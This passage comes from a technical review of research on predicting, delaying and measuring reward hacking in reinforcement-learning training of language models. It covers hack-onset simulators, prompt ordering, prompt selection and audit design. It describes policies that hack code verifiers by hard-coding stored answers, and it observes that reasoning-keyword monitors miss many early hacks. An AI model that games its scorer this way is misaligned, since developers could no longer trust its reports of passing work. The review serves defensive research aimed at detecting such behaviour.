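5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run, and record the hacking onset.

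Because the draws are random, each simulated run differs. Deng and colleagues simulated each recipe 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The update in step 4 works on logits. For one prompt, let $p_c$, $p_h$ and $p_o$ be the starting probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and another outcome. The starting logits are $\log(p_c/p_o)$ and $\log(p_h/p_o)$. Training adds an offset $\Delta$ to each logit, which is 0 at the start and then changes by

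$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\rho_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t+b_t).$$

Here $\rho_t$ depends on the learning rate, $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, and $b_t$ adds new ones. The actual program also smooths the term in brackets over successive steps.

Suppose a prompt starts with 30% correct answers, 2% hacks and 68% other outcomes. Earlier training has moved the offsets to 0.2 for correct answers and 1.0 for hacks, which makes the current probabilities 33.3% and 4.9%. The next batch leaves this prompt out but reinforces hacks on other prompts, giving $A_t=0.2$ and $b_t=0.8$ for hacking here and 0 for correct answers. With $\rho_t=1$, the hack offset becomes

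$$1.0+(0.2\times1.0+0.8)=2.0.$$

The probability of a hack rises from 4.9% to 12.4%. The three probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of a correct answer falls from 33.3% to 30.7% even though its offset has not changed. A real step would usually make a smaller change.

The simulator has to learn how much each prompt affects every other. With 992 problems and two classes that can spread (correct answers and hacks), a complete table would have about 3.9 million entries. Deng and colleagues instead give each combination of prompt and class two short vectors, $u$ for its influence on others and $v$ for its sensitivity to them. The new change is then

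$$b_t=v\cdot\overline{a\,u},$$

where $a$ is a rollout's advantage and the bar is an average over the batch. $A_t$ has the same form with its own vectors. The products of $u$ and $v$ play the part of the gradient kernel in the theory by Li and colleagues, but the simulator estimates them from real runs. It chooses the vectors that best predict how many rollouts of each class appeared at each step of those runs.

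### How accurate the predictions were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random prompt order. They then used it to predict the onset of hacking for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model and the Overwrite loophole. Each recipe had ten real runs. They used five to measure the median onset and the other five to produce an estimate to compare with the simulator's prediction. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

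| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error of simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Random order, 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
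| Random order, 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

A simulator can be a better way to compare prompt orders than real runs, because real runs vary so much. If the median of five runs of a recipe is off by a quarter on average, a developer who compares two orders with one run each will often pick the worse one.

The two zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never became dominant at the lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for any run that does not reach the threshold, so a prediction that onset will not occur during the run has no error. Without this recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

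The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. Its advantage was much smaller for early onsets. A cautious developer would want to know the step before which only a fifth of runs reach the threshold, and the simulator had an error score of 0.079 for this step, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

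Hacking tended to start earlier with more rollouts per prompt, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack. But the onset is measured in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so an earlier onset does not necessarily mean more hacking for the same amount of computation.

The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. Estimating the starting probabilities takes additional compute, which Deng and colleagues don't quantify. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 Overwrite problems, about a million in total, which is roughly 20 times as many as a typical training run of the larger model generates. A developer can reuse the estimates for any number of simulated orders, so the method makes most sense when there are many orders to compare. Sampling fewer answers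 would take less compute but would miss rare hacks.

### Eight orders compared

Deng and colleagues then designed several prompt orders by hand to delay hacking, used the simulator to predict how each would perform, and trained real models on the four with the most promising predictions. They compared these with a random order and three simple rules: hack-prone prompts first, hack-prone prompts last, and easy prompts first. The rules relied on how often the starting policy hacked or solved each prompt.

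The actual onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the four selected orders than with the other four. Clean accuracy, the rate of correct answers without hacking, was 4.7% higher before the onset in relative terms (for example, about 42% instead of 40%). The policies had almost twice as many steps to learn before hacking began, which could explain the gain even if the selected orders are no better for learning.

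Predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. If all four selected orders had later onsets than all four baselines, both in simulation and in real training, then ranking the orders at random within each group would still give an average correlation of 0.76. The simulator may be good at telling promising orders from poor ones but bad at finding the best of the promising ones.

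It is also unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator, because Deng and colleagues did not train models on any of the hand-designed orders that it ranked low. People who know which prompts are risky might have found good orders without the simulator. Deng and colleagues also do not describe the four selected orders, so other developers cannot copy them. The average for the baselines includes rules that may be worse than a random order, so a comparison with random order alone would be more useful to a developer.

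Hacking took over earlier with easy prompts first than with many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard prompts are left until the end, when few correct answers compete with a hack. A long series of such prompts could spread a hack quickly.

One could also expect the opposite, because practice on easy prompts should make the policy better at the hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov found that extra training in honest proofs kept a model mostly honest on puzzles where it had previously learnt to bluff. In the LeetCode runs, practice evidently did not outweigh the disadvantages of the order. That result comes from one model size and one loophole, and Deng and colleagues did not test their explanation by, for example, mixing some easy prompts into the later batches.

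ByteDance's schedule does not conflict with this finding. It put prompts with reliable scorers first, whether they were easy or hard.

### Gains in reasoning from easy-to-hard training

Developers often train from easy to hard because a policy that never solves a prompt learns nothing from it. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, divided problems into four levels and changed the mixture gradually. With the levels numbered from 0 to 3, their Gaussian schedule samples level $k$ at step $t$ of $T$ with a probability proportional to

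$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad x_t=3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Lowering $\beta$ moves training to harder problems sooner, and raising $\sigma$ mixes the difficulty levels more. With both at 0.5, batches halfway through training are about 77% medium problems, 17% hard and 6% easy. A second schedule follows a cosine curve and has no settings to choose.

The following figures are a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracies on the hard problems. Countdown is the number puzzle that *Countdown-Code* adapted, and Blocksworld is a planning task about stacking blocks.

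| Order | Countdown | Blocksworld | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random mixture | 18.1% | 26.3% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 31.5% | 5.8% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 18.9% | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 41.0% | 10.5% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 17.1% | 2.0% | 46.7% |
| Cosine | 15.8% | 0.0% | 47.6% |

The best Gaussian setting more than doubled accuracy on Countdown but did much worse than a random mixture on Blocksworld. In their main comparison with other methods, Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three Gaussian settings for each task, which favours their method. A developer who had to choose one setting in advance could easily have lost accuracy.

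Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering problems by difficulty. They generated arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could control exactly, then compared random order with two schedules that moved towards harder problems and two that moved towards easier ones, all with the same number of updates. On the hardest problems of one arithmetic type, a one-billion-parameter model scored 3% before training, 27% after GRPO in random order and 28% after GRPO from easy to hard. The other models showed equally small differences.

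Mordig and colleagues tested fixed schedules on artificial problems, and they measured final accuracy rather than the speed of learning. An adaptive schedule might therefore still help, or a fixed one might save time. But their result shows that a random mixture can be hard to beat, presumably because it contains enough easy problems for learning to start.

Neither study measured a hack rate. Parashar and colleagues warn that too many trivial problems can teach a policy to give short, superficial answers that fail on harder problems, which they call reward hacking. But their evidence is lower accuracy on the harder problems, which doesn't show that the policy exploited a scorer's errors. An order that improves reasoning with a sound verifier could still make a hack spread sooner when the verifier has a loophole, as easy-first training did on LeetCode. A developer who trains from easy to hard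 should check the hack rate separately, particularly once the hard prompts begin.

### Prompts that spread hacking

Deng and colleagues also use the simulator's vectors to rank the prompts by how much reinforcing a hack on one raises the policy's tendency to hack the others, through the term $b_t$. A prompt that the policy often hacks can rank below one that it rarely hacks if reinforcing the frequent hack has less effect on other prompts.

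The paper includes one program for each of the three highest-ranked prompts in the Lazy runs. The first is an obvious hack that returns a stored answer for each visible example and 0 for anything else. The second is less clear. The task is to find the smallest number of copy and paste operations that turn one letter into $n$ letters, and the program returns $n$ for any $n$ above 1. This is correct whenever $n$ is prime, so the program could be a genuine attempt that fails on other numbers. The third reverses some strings and joins them, and it also looks more like a poor solution than a stored answer.

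Deng and colleagues say that stored answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed the examples, but later came to dominate. An audit that counts only initial failures would therefore underweight the prompts where stored answers begin. They also say that real runs confirmed the benefit of identifying high-risk prompts, but the runs they report only reordered the prompts and did not remove the highest-ranked ones.

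Removing the top-ranked prompts might not delay hacking. Another prompt could start the same hack a few steps later, or the removed prompts could include some on which the scorer usually catches the hack. To find out, a developer could remove the top 5% and compare when hacking starts with when it starts in runs that remove a random 5% or the 5% with the highest initial hack rates. Each version would need several runs because the onset varies so much. In the meantime, the ranking is useful for deciding which tests to inspect first.

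### Forecasting from early checkpoints

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to forecast hacking after training has started. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions without reasoning, then had this copy reason about each problem. They gave the first few words of its reasoning to the original model and counted how often the original went on to hack. They weighted each hack by the probability that the original model would write those words, divided by the probability that the copy would. If the copy writes them 1% of the time and the original once in a million, the weight is 0.0001.

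At first, the estimates were too low by a factor of between a few hundred and 100,000. Their trend over the first few checkpoints was more useful, and perfectly separated six cases in which hacking later exceeded 10% from ten in which it did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on hacks, so the test was much easier than forecasting a real run. The experiment also used fine-tuning on example hacks instead of reinforcement learning.

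In one study, early hacks often looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the policy's reasoning contained no words such as "exploit" or "cheat" in 62.5% of the hacks, compared with 16.7% at a later checkpoint. A monitor that searches the reasoning for such words would have missed most of the early hacks.

### Limits of predicting and delaying hacking

SimHack needs a detector that can label every rollout in the reference runs. For LeetCode, Deng and colleagues had a full set of hidden tests. For short stories scored by a reward model, a developer would need a separate judge of what counts as a hack, and any exploit the judge missed would be absent from the simulation. The method also assumes that a few classes are enough to describe the policy's behaviour, although developers could add more to the simulator.

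The simulator works only for prompts that appeared in the reference runs, because each prompt has its own vectors, so adding new prompts requires new runs. A hack may also emerge in the larger model but not in a small reference model, and the simulator cannot predict an exploit that is absent from the reference runs. All the experiments used small Qwen3 models that answered without extended reasoning.

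In other settings, hacking may be too rare in the reference runs for the simulator to learn from. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that across many variations of reinforcement learning on coding problems, models learnt to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

Delaying the onset of hacking helps most when the onset falls after the planned end of training. If an order moves the onset from step 100 to step 197, a 150-step run ends before hacking becomes dominant, but a 300-step run still reaches it. Even the shorter run may teach the policy to hack, because the threshold is half of all rollouts, and a policy that hacks 40% of the time stays below it. Most developers would want to stop much earlier, and Deng and colleagues do not report how well the simulator predicts a lower threshold, such as 5%.

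A developer who already has a detector can run it during training and stop when the hack rate starts to rise. The simulator, however, can compare many orders before training begins. A developer without a simulator could start from a random order, include in every batch some prompts that the policy usually solves, and leave the prompts with the least reliable scorers until late in the run. The experiments on order and dilution make this a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested the combination.

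## Whether fewer prompts preserve performance, and how to test it

A smaller prompt set is easier to audit. With the same budget for extra tests or a stronger judge, a developer who trains on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000 can check ten times as many answers per prompt. Training may also cost less. But a small set is useful only if the policy learns roughly as much from it as from the full set, and three studies from 2025 report that it can.

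Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, kept the prompts whose answers varied most in reward-model score. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, kept the prompts on which the policy improved at about its average pace. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* favours the prompts that the starting policy failed most often.

| Prompts kept | Share of the set | Measure | Selected prompts | Random prompts, same number | All prompts |
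|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest preference variance | 10% | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 37.0% | Not tested | 36.5% at its peak |
| Highest LIMR score | 16% | Average of three mathematics tests | 58.1% | 49.4% | 57.0% |
| Hardest, for Qwen3-4B | 10% | Gain on GSM8K, in points | 34.2 | 29.5 | Not tested |

All three studies measured benchmark performance, and none measured a hack rate.

### Prompts whose answers get different scores

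To calculate a prompt's preference variance, Guo and colleagues sampled five answers and scored them with a reward model $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each pair of scores into a predicted preference, and the preference variance is the average squared distance of these predictions from one half:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)-\tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

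Preference variance is 0 if all the answers have the same score, and it cannot exceed 0.25. If three answers score 4, 1 and 1, two of the three pairs differ by 3 points and contribute 0.205 each, while the third contributes 0. The preference variance is the average over the three pairs, 0.14.

Preference variance depends entirely on the reward model. A prompt with five honest answers that all score 1 has a preference variance of 0. If one answer is replaced by one that scores 4 by exploiting the reward model, the variance rises to 0.08 and the prompt ranks higher.

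Guo and colleagues justify the method with a proof that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance under the policy's own implicit rewards. The proof ignores the labels, because it assumes that the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from the policy. Before the first DPO update, every implicit reward is 0, so every prompt has zero variance and the bound implies that no prompt can change the policy. In practice, DPO learns from its first step because the labels identify the answer to favour. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

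In the first experiments, Guo and colleagues split two datasets by preference variance and trained two models with DPO on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. The top half beat the random half in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with an average of 1.9. However, each win rate has a standard error of one to two points.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts, using the dataset's own labels. This model finished with a win rate of 37.0%, while a model trained on the full set peaked at 36.5% and finished at 36.4%. Guo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but half a point is well within the noise. However, they compared their final model with the other run's best checkpoint, which favours the full set, so the result is reasonable evidence that using a tenth of the data did not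 greatly harm performance.

The experiment had no run with a random 10%, so it doesn't show that preference variance chose a better tenth than chance would have. When Qi and colleagues made that comparison on UltraFeedback with another model, training on a random tenth of the pairs worked almost as well as training on all of them. Much of UltraFeedback may therefore be redundant for DPO.

Guo and colleagues also describe the labels as human annotations, although UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge on AlpacaEval 2, and it may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

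### Prompts that improve at the average pace

LIMR starts with a training run on the full set, in this case 8,523 competition mathematics problems. It records each problem's reward $r_i^k$ in each pass $k$ through the data and compares it with the average reward over all problems, $\bar r^k$:

$$s_i=1-\frac{\sum_k (r_i^k-\bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1-\bar r^k)^2}.$$

Suppose the average reward is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in three passes. A problem with rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.98, and a problem that the policy always solves scores 0. If the policy always gets a problem wrong but formats its answer properly, the reward is −0.5 each time and the score is about −2. Li, Zou and Liu kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6.

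They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on each set. The selected problems beat a random sample of the same size by 8.7 points on average, including 12 points on a 500-problem test. This difference is too large to come from the choice of test questions, but they do not report repeated training runs.

The model trained on LIMR's selection scored only 1.1 points higher than the one trained on the full set. It gave seven more correct answers on the 500-problem test and three more out of 160 on another, and the two models tied on the third. LIMR's selection therefore seems to have preserved performance without clearly improving it.

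Li and colleagues rewarded correct final answers and tested the policy in a similar way, so they would not have noticed correct answers reached through invented reasoning. A more harmful hack could also distort the selection of prompts. If a policy learns a hack that works on most prompts, the average reward rises, and the rewards on those prompts follow the average closely, so LIMR would give those prompts high scores.

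### The hardest tenth under a fixed budget

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* studies which prompts a developer should acquire when the budget covers only a tenth of them. The researchers sampled five answers to each problem in GSM8K and ten to each problem in a task about tracking shuffled objects. They then compared training on the hardest 10% of prompts, the easiest 10%, 10% from around the median, and a random 10%. Every run had 1,000 GRPO steps, with one prompt and eight rollouts per step. The figures below are accuracy gains in percentage points.

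| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
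| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

The paper emphasises the gap between the hardest and easiest prompts, which exceeds 30 points in some cases. But a developer who doesn't screen prompts would use a random sample, and on GSM8K the hardest prompts beat that by only about one to five points. The gaps are larger on shuffled objects, but that dataset has 125 training problems, so each subset contained just 12, and a run repeated each of them about 80 times.

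Hard prompts may have done better because they produced more updates. GRPO needs rollouts with mixed rewards to update the model. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the eight rollouts had mixed rewards on 34% of steps for the hardest prompts and 19% for the random ones. Dynamic sampling might have closed much of the gap.

Another experiment compared training on hard problems, which the starting policy solved less than 25% of the time, with training on a mixed set. On GSM8K, the 343 to 409 hard problems gave accuracies of 84% to 92%, and the mixed set gave 77% to 85%. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* calls the mixed set "All", but that set contained only 1,000 of the 7,473 problems, because each run had 1,000 steps with one prompt per step. The experiment therefore does not show that a small set matches the whole of GSM8K.

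The researchers also report that only the hardest prompts improved results on a difficult competition, but the gain was one problem, from five solved to six out of 15. They do not report repeated runs for any of these comparisons.

### Comparisons with more repeated runs

Studies from 2026 with many more runs found smaller benefits or none. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics, logic and science prompts. They compared 13 configurations with the same GRPO settings, running each with 12 random seeds. Ordinary training with uniform sampling raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 7.8 points. Four methods that discarded some rollouts and four that reweighted them showed no clear improvement over uniform sampling, since the 95% interval for every difference included zero. Three methods that changed the mix of subjects during training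 did no better than a fixed, equal mix.

One of the methods kept only prompts with measured success rates strictly between 20% and 80%, or two or three correct answers out of five rollouts. Bae and colleagues had gained several points from a similar filter, but their system kept sampling until the batch was full. The filter in *DataFlex-RL* did not replace discarded prompts, so its updates used less data. These filters also acted on each batch after the policy had generated its rollouts, whereas LIMR chose a fixed set in advance, so the results do not directly contradict LIMR.

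The choice of benchmarks affected which method looked best. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations by five mathematics tests and one science test, then by all 12 benchmarks, which included logic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. A small set that preserves mathematics scores may therefore lose performance on other tasks. LIMR's results come only from mathematics, and those for the hardest tenth come from mathematics and one object-tracking task.

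*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* found a reliable gain on two of its six models from choosing prompts with predicted success rates near one half. When the runs generated equal numbers of tokens, the gains were 1.7 points on one model (54 seeds) and 0.8 on the other (60 seeds). With equal training time, they fell to 1.0 and 0.5. Both gains replicated on new seeds and on 1,543 new problems. But ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them, so a baseline with a poorly chosen learning rate could easily make a selection method look better than it is.

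That study also came closer than most to checking for hacking. Its usual verifier accepted the last number in a response if the policy did not box its final answer, and some policies gradually stopped using the box. A stricter verifier prevented this without lowering accuracy. The drift was harmless, but accuracy under the lenient verifier would not have revealed it.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, measured how strongly each problem engaged 46 attention heads (components of a language model) that they had linked to reasoning. Selecting the tenth of problems with the lowest engagement beat random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks, although one might expect high engagement to be better. They conclude that the best data depends on the training setting, and they do not claim a fixed ranking of problem quality.

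### Discarding rollouts that oppose the rest of the batch

Instead of removing prompts, influence-based filtering keeps them all and discards individual rollouts before each PPO update. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, estimate whether a rollout will help by comparing two gradients:

$$I_i=\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\nabla J_i(\theta),\qquad f(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_j\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x_j).$$

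Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J_i$ is rollout $i$'s part of the PPO objective. The function $f$ rises when the policy makes high-advantage answers in the batch more likely. If $I_i$ is negative, training on rollout $i$ works against the batch as a whole, and the method can discard that rollout.

Hu and colleagues used this to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. Discarding about half the rollouts halved the time per update, and the policy overtook ordinary PPO in less than half as many rounds, so the total running time fell to about a quarter. They measured toxicity on a separate test set with a different detector, which guards against a policy that has only learnt to exploit the training detector. They did not report a hack rate.

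In simpler tasks such as navigating a grid, discarding rollout data at random did much worse than ordinary PPO, so the gains came from choosing which data to discard. In one of these tasks, the most harmful data tended to have inaccurate advantages. PPO estimates advantages with a critic, which GRPO doesn't have, so the benefit may not carry over to GRPO. Hu and colleagues also found that discarding all the data with negative scores often removed too much, and they reported results for the best share to discard among those they tried.

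This filter does not reliably remove hacks, because $f$ uses the training reward. If replies that open with "Okay" earn extra reward on every prompt, the updates that reinforce the word point in similar directions and have positive influence. The filter might even discard honest replies whose updates oppose them.

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, avoid part of this problem by comparing each rollout with solutions that people prefer. They calculate the direction in which the policy would move if it imitated these solutions, discard rollouts that oppose it, and give more weight to those that match it best. On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 70.7% with ordinary PPO to 74.8%. Both figures are averages over five runs and score the most common of several answers to each question. In a test with a smaller model, discarding a random half of the rollouts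 did worse than the full method.

Shu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers. Its judgments matched human labels on 93 of 100 examples. Flawed reasoning was more common in the rollouts the filter discarded than in those it kept. This is evidence that the filter can find some false positives, but the comparison covers only the training data and doesn't measure how often the finished policy hacks. One of the three categories of flawed reasoning also includes correct solutions that skip steps, which need not be hacks.

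Both methods still generate rollouts for every prompt. A developer could use the scores to find prompts whose rewarded rollouts repeatedly have negative influence and audit those first, but neither team tested this.

### The full cost of a smaller set

Training on 10% of the prompts saves less than 90% of the rollouts, because the developer first has to find that 10%. Suppose there are 100,000 prompts. Screening them with eight rollouts each takes 800,000 rollouts, and one pass over the selected 10,000 with 16 rollouts each takes another 160,000. The total is 960,000, which is 40% less than the 1.6 million needed for one pass over the full set with 16 rollouts each.

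In general, if a developer keeps a fraction $f$ of the prompts, screens with $m$ rollouts per prompt, and trains for $E$ passes with $n$ rollouts per prompt, the saving in rollouts is

$$1-f-\frac{m}{nE}.$$

Prompts need to be screened only once, so the saving in the example rises to 73% with three passes over either set. But with equal passes, training on the small set takes only a tenth as many steps, and it may need more to reach the same performance.

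| Plan | Screening or trial rollouts | Training rollouts | Total | Compared with full set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All prompts, one pass | 0 | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 | |
| Screen with 8, train on 10% for one pass | 800,000 | 160,000 | 960,000 | 40% less |
| Screen with 4, train on 10% for one pass | 400,000 | 160,000 | 560,000 | 65% less |
| Screen with 8, train on 10% for ten passes | 800,000 | 1,600,000 | 2,400,000 | 50% more |
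| Trial run on all prompts, then train on 10% for one pass | 1,600,000 | 160,000 | 1,760,000 | 10% more |

As the last row shows, LIMR's scores come from a full training run, so it cannot save compute on a single model. The selection saves compute only if the developer reuses the prompts for later runs.

Counting rollouts understates the time saved, because the developer generates and scores the screening rollouts but does not train on them. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generating rollouts took at least half of GRPO's training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Screening with eight rollouts and training for one pass saves 65% of the time if generation takes exactly half, and 50% if it takes 80%. Generation's share depends on the hardware and software. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, the updates took 61% of the time.

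*Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to screen prompts with less computation. It uses one rollout per prompt and measures how the model's internal state changes as it reasons, without needing rewards or correct answers for the full pool. At that rate, the example would take 260,000 rollouts, a reduction of 84%. The selected prompts outperformed those chosen by other training-free methods on mathematics and medical questions, but Wu, Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy, not hacking.

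A developer can also reuse the screening rollouts for training. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes Pilot-Commit, which samples a few rollouts for many prompts, then samples the rest only for the prompts it selects. Suppose each step starts with 256 prompts and trains on 128, with 16 rollouts each. Dynamic sampling would generate all 16 for every prompt, or 4,096 in total. Pilot-Commit could generate four for every prompt and 12 more for each of the 128 it selects, or 2,560 in total. Ordinary GRPO on 128 prompts would need 2,048.

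These totals exclude auditing for hacks, which also takes less work with fewer prompts. If the developer runs a stricter judge on 16 answers per prompt, checking 10,000 selected prompts takes 160,000 judgements, instead of 1.6 million for the full set. For a developer trying to limit hacking, easier auditing may be a better reason to use fewer prompts than the saving in training.

Repeating a small set of prompts can reinforce a hack that works on only one of them, because each later pass gives the policy another chance to earn reward with the hack. Training on each prompt only once avoids this. None of the studies described here measured whether repetition reinforces such hacks.

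### A fair test

To test whether a selected set preserves performance and limits hacking, a developer needs at least three groups of training runs: one with the selected prompts, one with an equal number of random prompts, and one with the full set. The random group shows whether the selection mattered, which ByteDance's Pre-PPO results don't establish. Each run in this group should use a new random sample, since any one sample might be unusually good or bad. If coding prompts make up a larger share of the selected set than of the pool, a second random group with the selected set's mix of subjects would separate the effect of subject from that of the selection rule.

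All runs should have the same number of training steps, prompts per step and rollouts per prompt, so prompts in the smaller sets will repeat more often. To judge whether selection is also economical, the developer can compare the runs again at equal total cost, including the cost of screening. The developer should tune the learning rate separately for each group, because different prompts can produce updates of different sizes.

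The developer should measure the results with a judge that was not used to select the prompts or train the policy. A policy that has learnt to score well on one reward model will also score well when that model evaluates it. The developer can use hidden tests for coding prompts and, for prompts with rubrics, a panel of stronger judges like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used to measure their exploitation rate. A judge related to the reward model is a weaker check than an unrelated one, since it may make the same mistakes.

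Comparing the groups requires a hack rate as well as a performance score for each. Two policies might both solve 60% of coding problems honestly, while one hacks another 5% and the other hacks 20%. The second policy's reports that its code passes are much less trustworthy. The developer should measure both hack rate and performance on the same held-out prompts, drawn from the original pool. Hack rates on the training prompts are not comparable between groups, because a selection rule can lower the rate by removing the prompts that are easiest to hack, without changing the policy's behaviour on similar prompts.

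The developer should decide before training which checkpoint to compare, because choosing the one with the best score afterward inflates the result. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The simplest rule is to use the last checkpoint of every run. A developer who plans to stop before hacking becomes common could instead use the last checkpoint before the hack rate on a separate validation set exceeds 5%, and apply that rule to all groups. Reporting the hack rate at the last step is still useful, since stopping early can hide how quickly it was rising.

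### How many answers and runs are needed

Suppose the true hack rate is 10% with the full set and 5% with the selected one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With $p_1=0.10$, $p_2=0.05$ and their average $\bar p=0.075$, this gives about 435 independent answers per group. Rarer hacks require more answers, about 4,700 per group to distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate.

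Answers to the same prompt are correlated, because a prompt with a loophole tends to produce several hacks. With $k$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. If $k$ is 4 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the developer needs about 1,090 answers from 272 prompts. Taking one answer from each of 435 prompts would be more efficient, because it requires only 435 answers.

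These numbers apply to the difference between two particular policies. To compare the two prompt sets, the developer also has to account for variation between training runs, which was large in the experiments behind SimHack. If hack rates from repeated runs on the same prompts have a standard deviation of three percentage points, detecting a difference of five points takes six runs per group, even if the developer measures each policy's hack rate perfectly. With eight runs per group, about 185 answers from each run's policy would be enough. If the standard deviation is five points, the minimum is 16 runs per group. These estimates are slightly low because they treat the variation between runs as known.

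To show that a small prompt set preserves performance, the developer should first choose the largest acceptable loss, say two percentage points, and then test whether a larger loss can be ruled out. Failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. If models trained on the small and full sets both have a true accuracy of 60%, ruling out a loss of more than two points takes about 7,400 independent answers from each, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. Testing both on the same questions reduces this number, but a competition with 30 problems is still far too small.

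### Controls used in the published studies

The table covers the subset experiments and the filtering methods. Answer checks on new questions count as only partly independent evaluation, because they can miss the same errors as the training verifier.

| Study | Random comparison of equal size | Equal training steps | Repeated runs | Separate judge | Hack rate | Checkpoint compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
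| Guo and colleagues, top 10% | No, only for halves | No, two passes over each set | None reported | Partly: labels from GPT-4, judge GPT-4 Turbo | No | Last for the subset, best and last for the full set |
| Li and colleagues, LIMR | Yes | Not stated | None reported | Partly | No | Not stated |
| *Hard Examples Are All You Need* | Yes | Yes | None reported | Partly | No | Not stated |
| Liang and colleagues | Main baseline used all rollouts | Yes | 12 | Partly | No | Runs of fixed length |
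| *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* | Yes | Equal tokens, also equal time | 54 to 60 in the main comparisons | Partly, with a stricter verifier as a check | No, but tracked a drift in answer format | First after the token budget ran out |
| Shu and colleagues | Yes, on one model | No, training could stop early | 5 | Partly | No, but labelled flawed reasoning in training rollouts | Set by the stopping rule |
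| Hu and colleagues | Yes, in the simpler tasks | Compared round by round | 3 in the simpler tasks | Yes, a different toxicity detector | No | Several rounds |
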